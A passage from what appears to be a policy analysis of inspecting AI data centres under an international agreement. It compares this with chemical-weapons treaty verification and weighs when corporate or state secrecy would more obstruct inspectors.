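PhRMA supported the chemical treaty too, according to the fact sheet. The trade association accepted one set of inspectors and resisted another, which suggests the terms of inspection mattered more than any general dislike of it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later published a report in which experts from the drug and biotechnology industries worked out how inspectors could monitor their plants.

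Mahley thought the chemical system worked because relevant plants were few and recognisable, so finding an undeclared one would itself raise questions. Large data centres resemble chemical plants more than biological laboratories in this respect. An undeclared site with 130 megawatts of cooling would also raise questions, though a few hundred chips in an office block would not. But AI inspectors have no equivalent of a chemical sample, and the workload records they need may contain the company's most valuable methods.

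### When each kind of secrecy is the greater obstacle

Company secrecy is likely to obstruct inspection more than state secrecy when a government signs an agreement before passing laws to compel and compensate companies. It is also a greater obstacle when inspectors need a warrant but have only weak suspicion, when the useful evidence and the trade secrets are in the same records, or when a company gains nothing by cooperating. A legislature can deal with most of these problems in advance, for example by requiring routine visits and giving companies access to chips only if they accept them.

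State secrecy is the greater obstacle when the site also does intelligence or weapons work, when the inspectors come from a likely enemy, or when a security agency can refuse without explaining itself. Laws help less in these cases because the government that would enforce them is the one that wants to refuse. But a leader who wants the agreement can overrule the agency. A ministry's site that only trains models could then open to inspectors faster than a company's, without going to court.

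The reference site is on a military base and may be used for other secret work, so it would probably be harder to inspect if the ministry owned it than if a company did. A company that runs classified jobs for the ministry in its own building could be harder still to inspect. Inspectors would need the company's consent or a warrant to enter, and then the ministry's permission to see what the chips had been doing.
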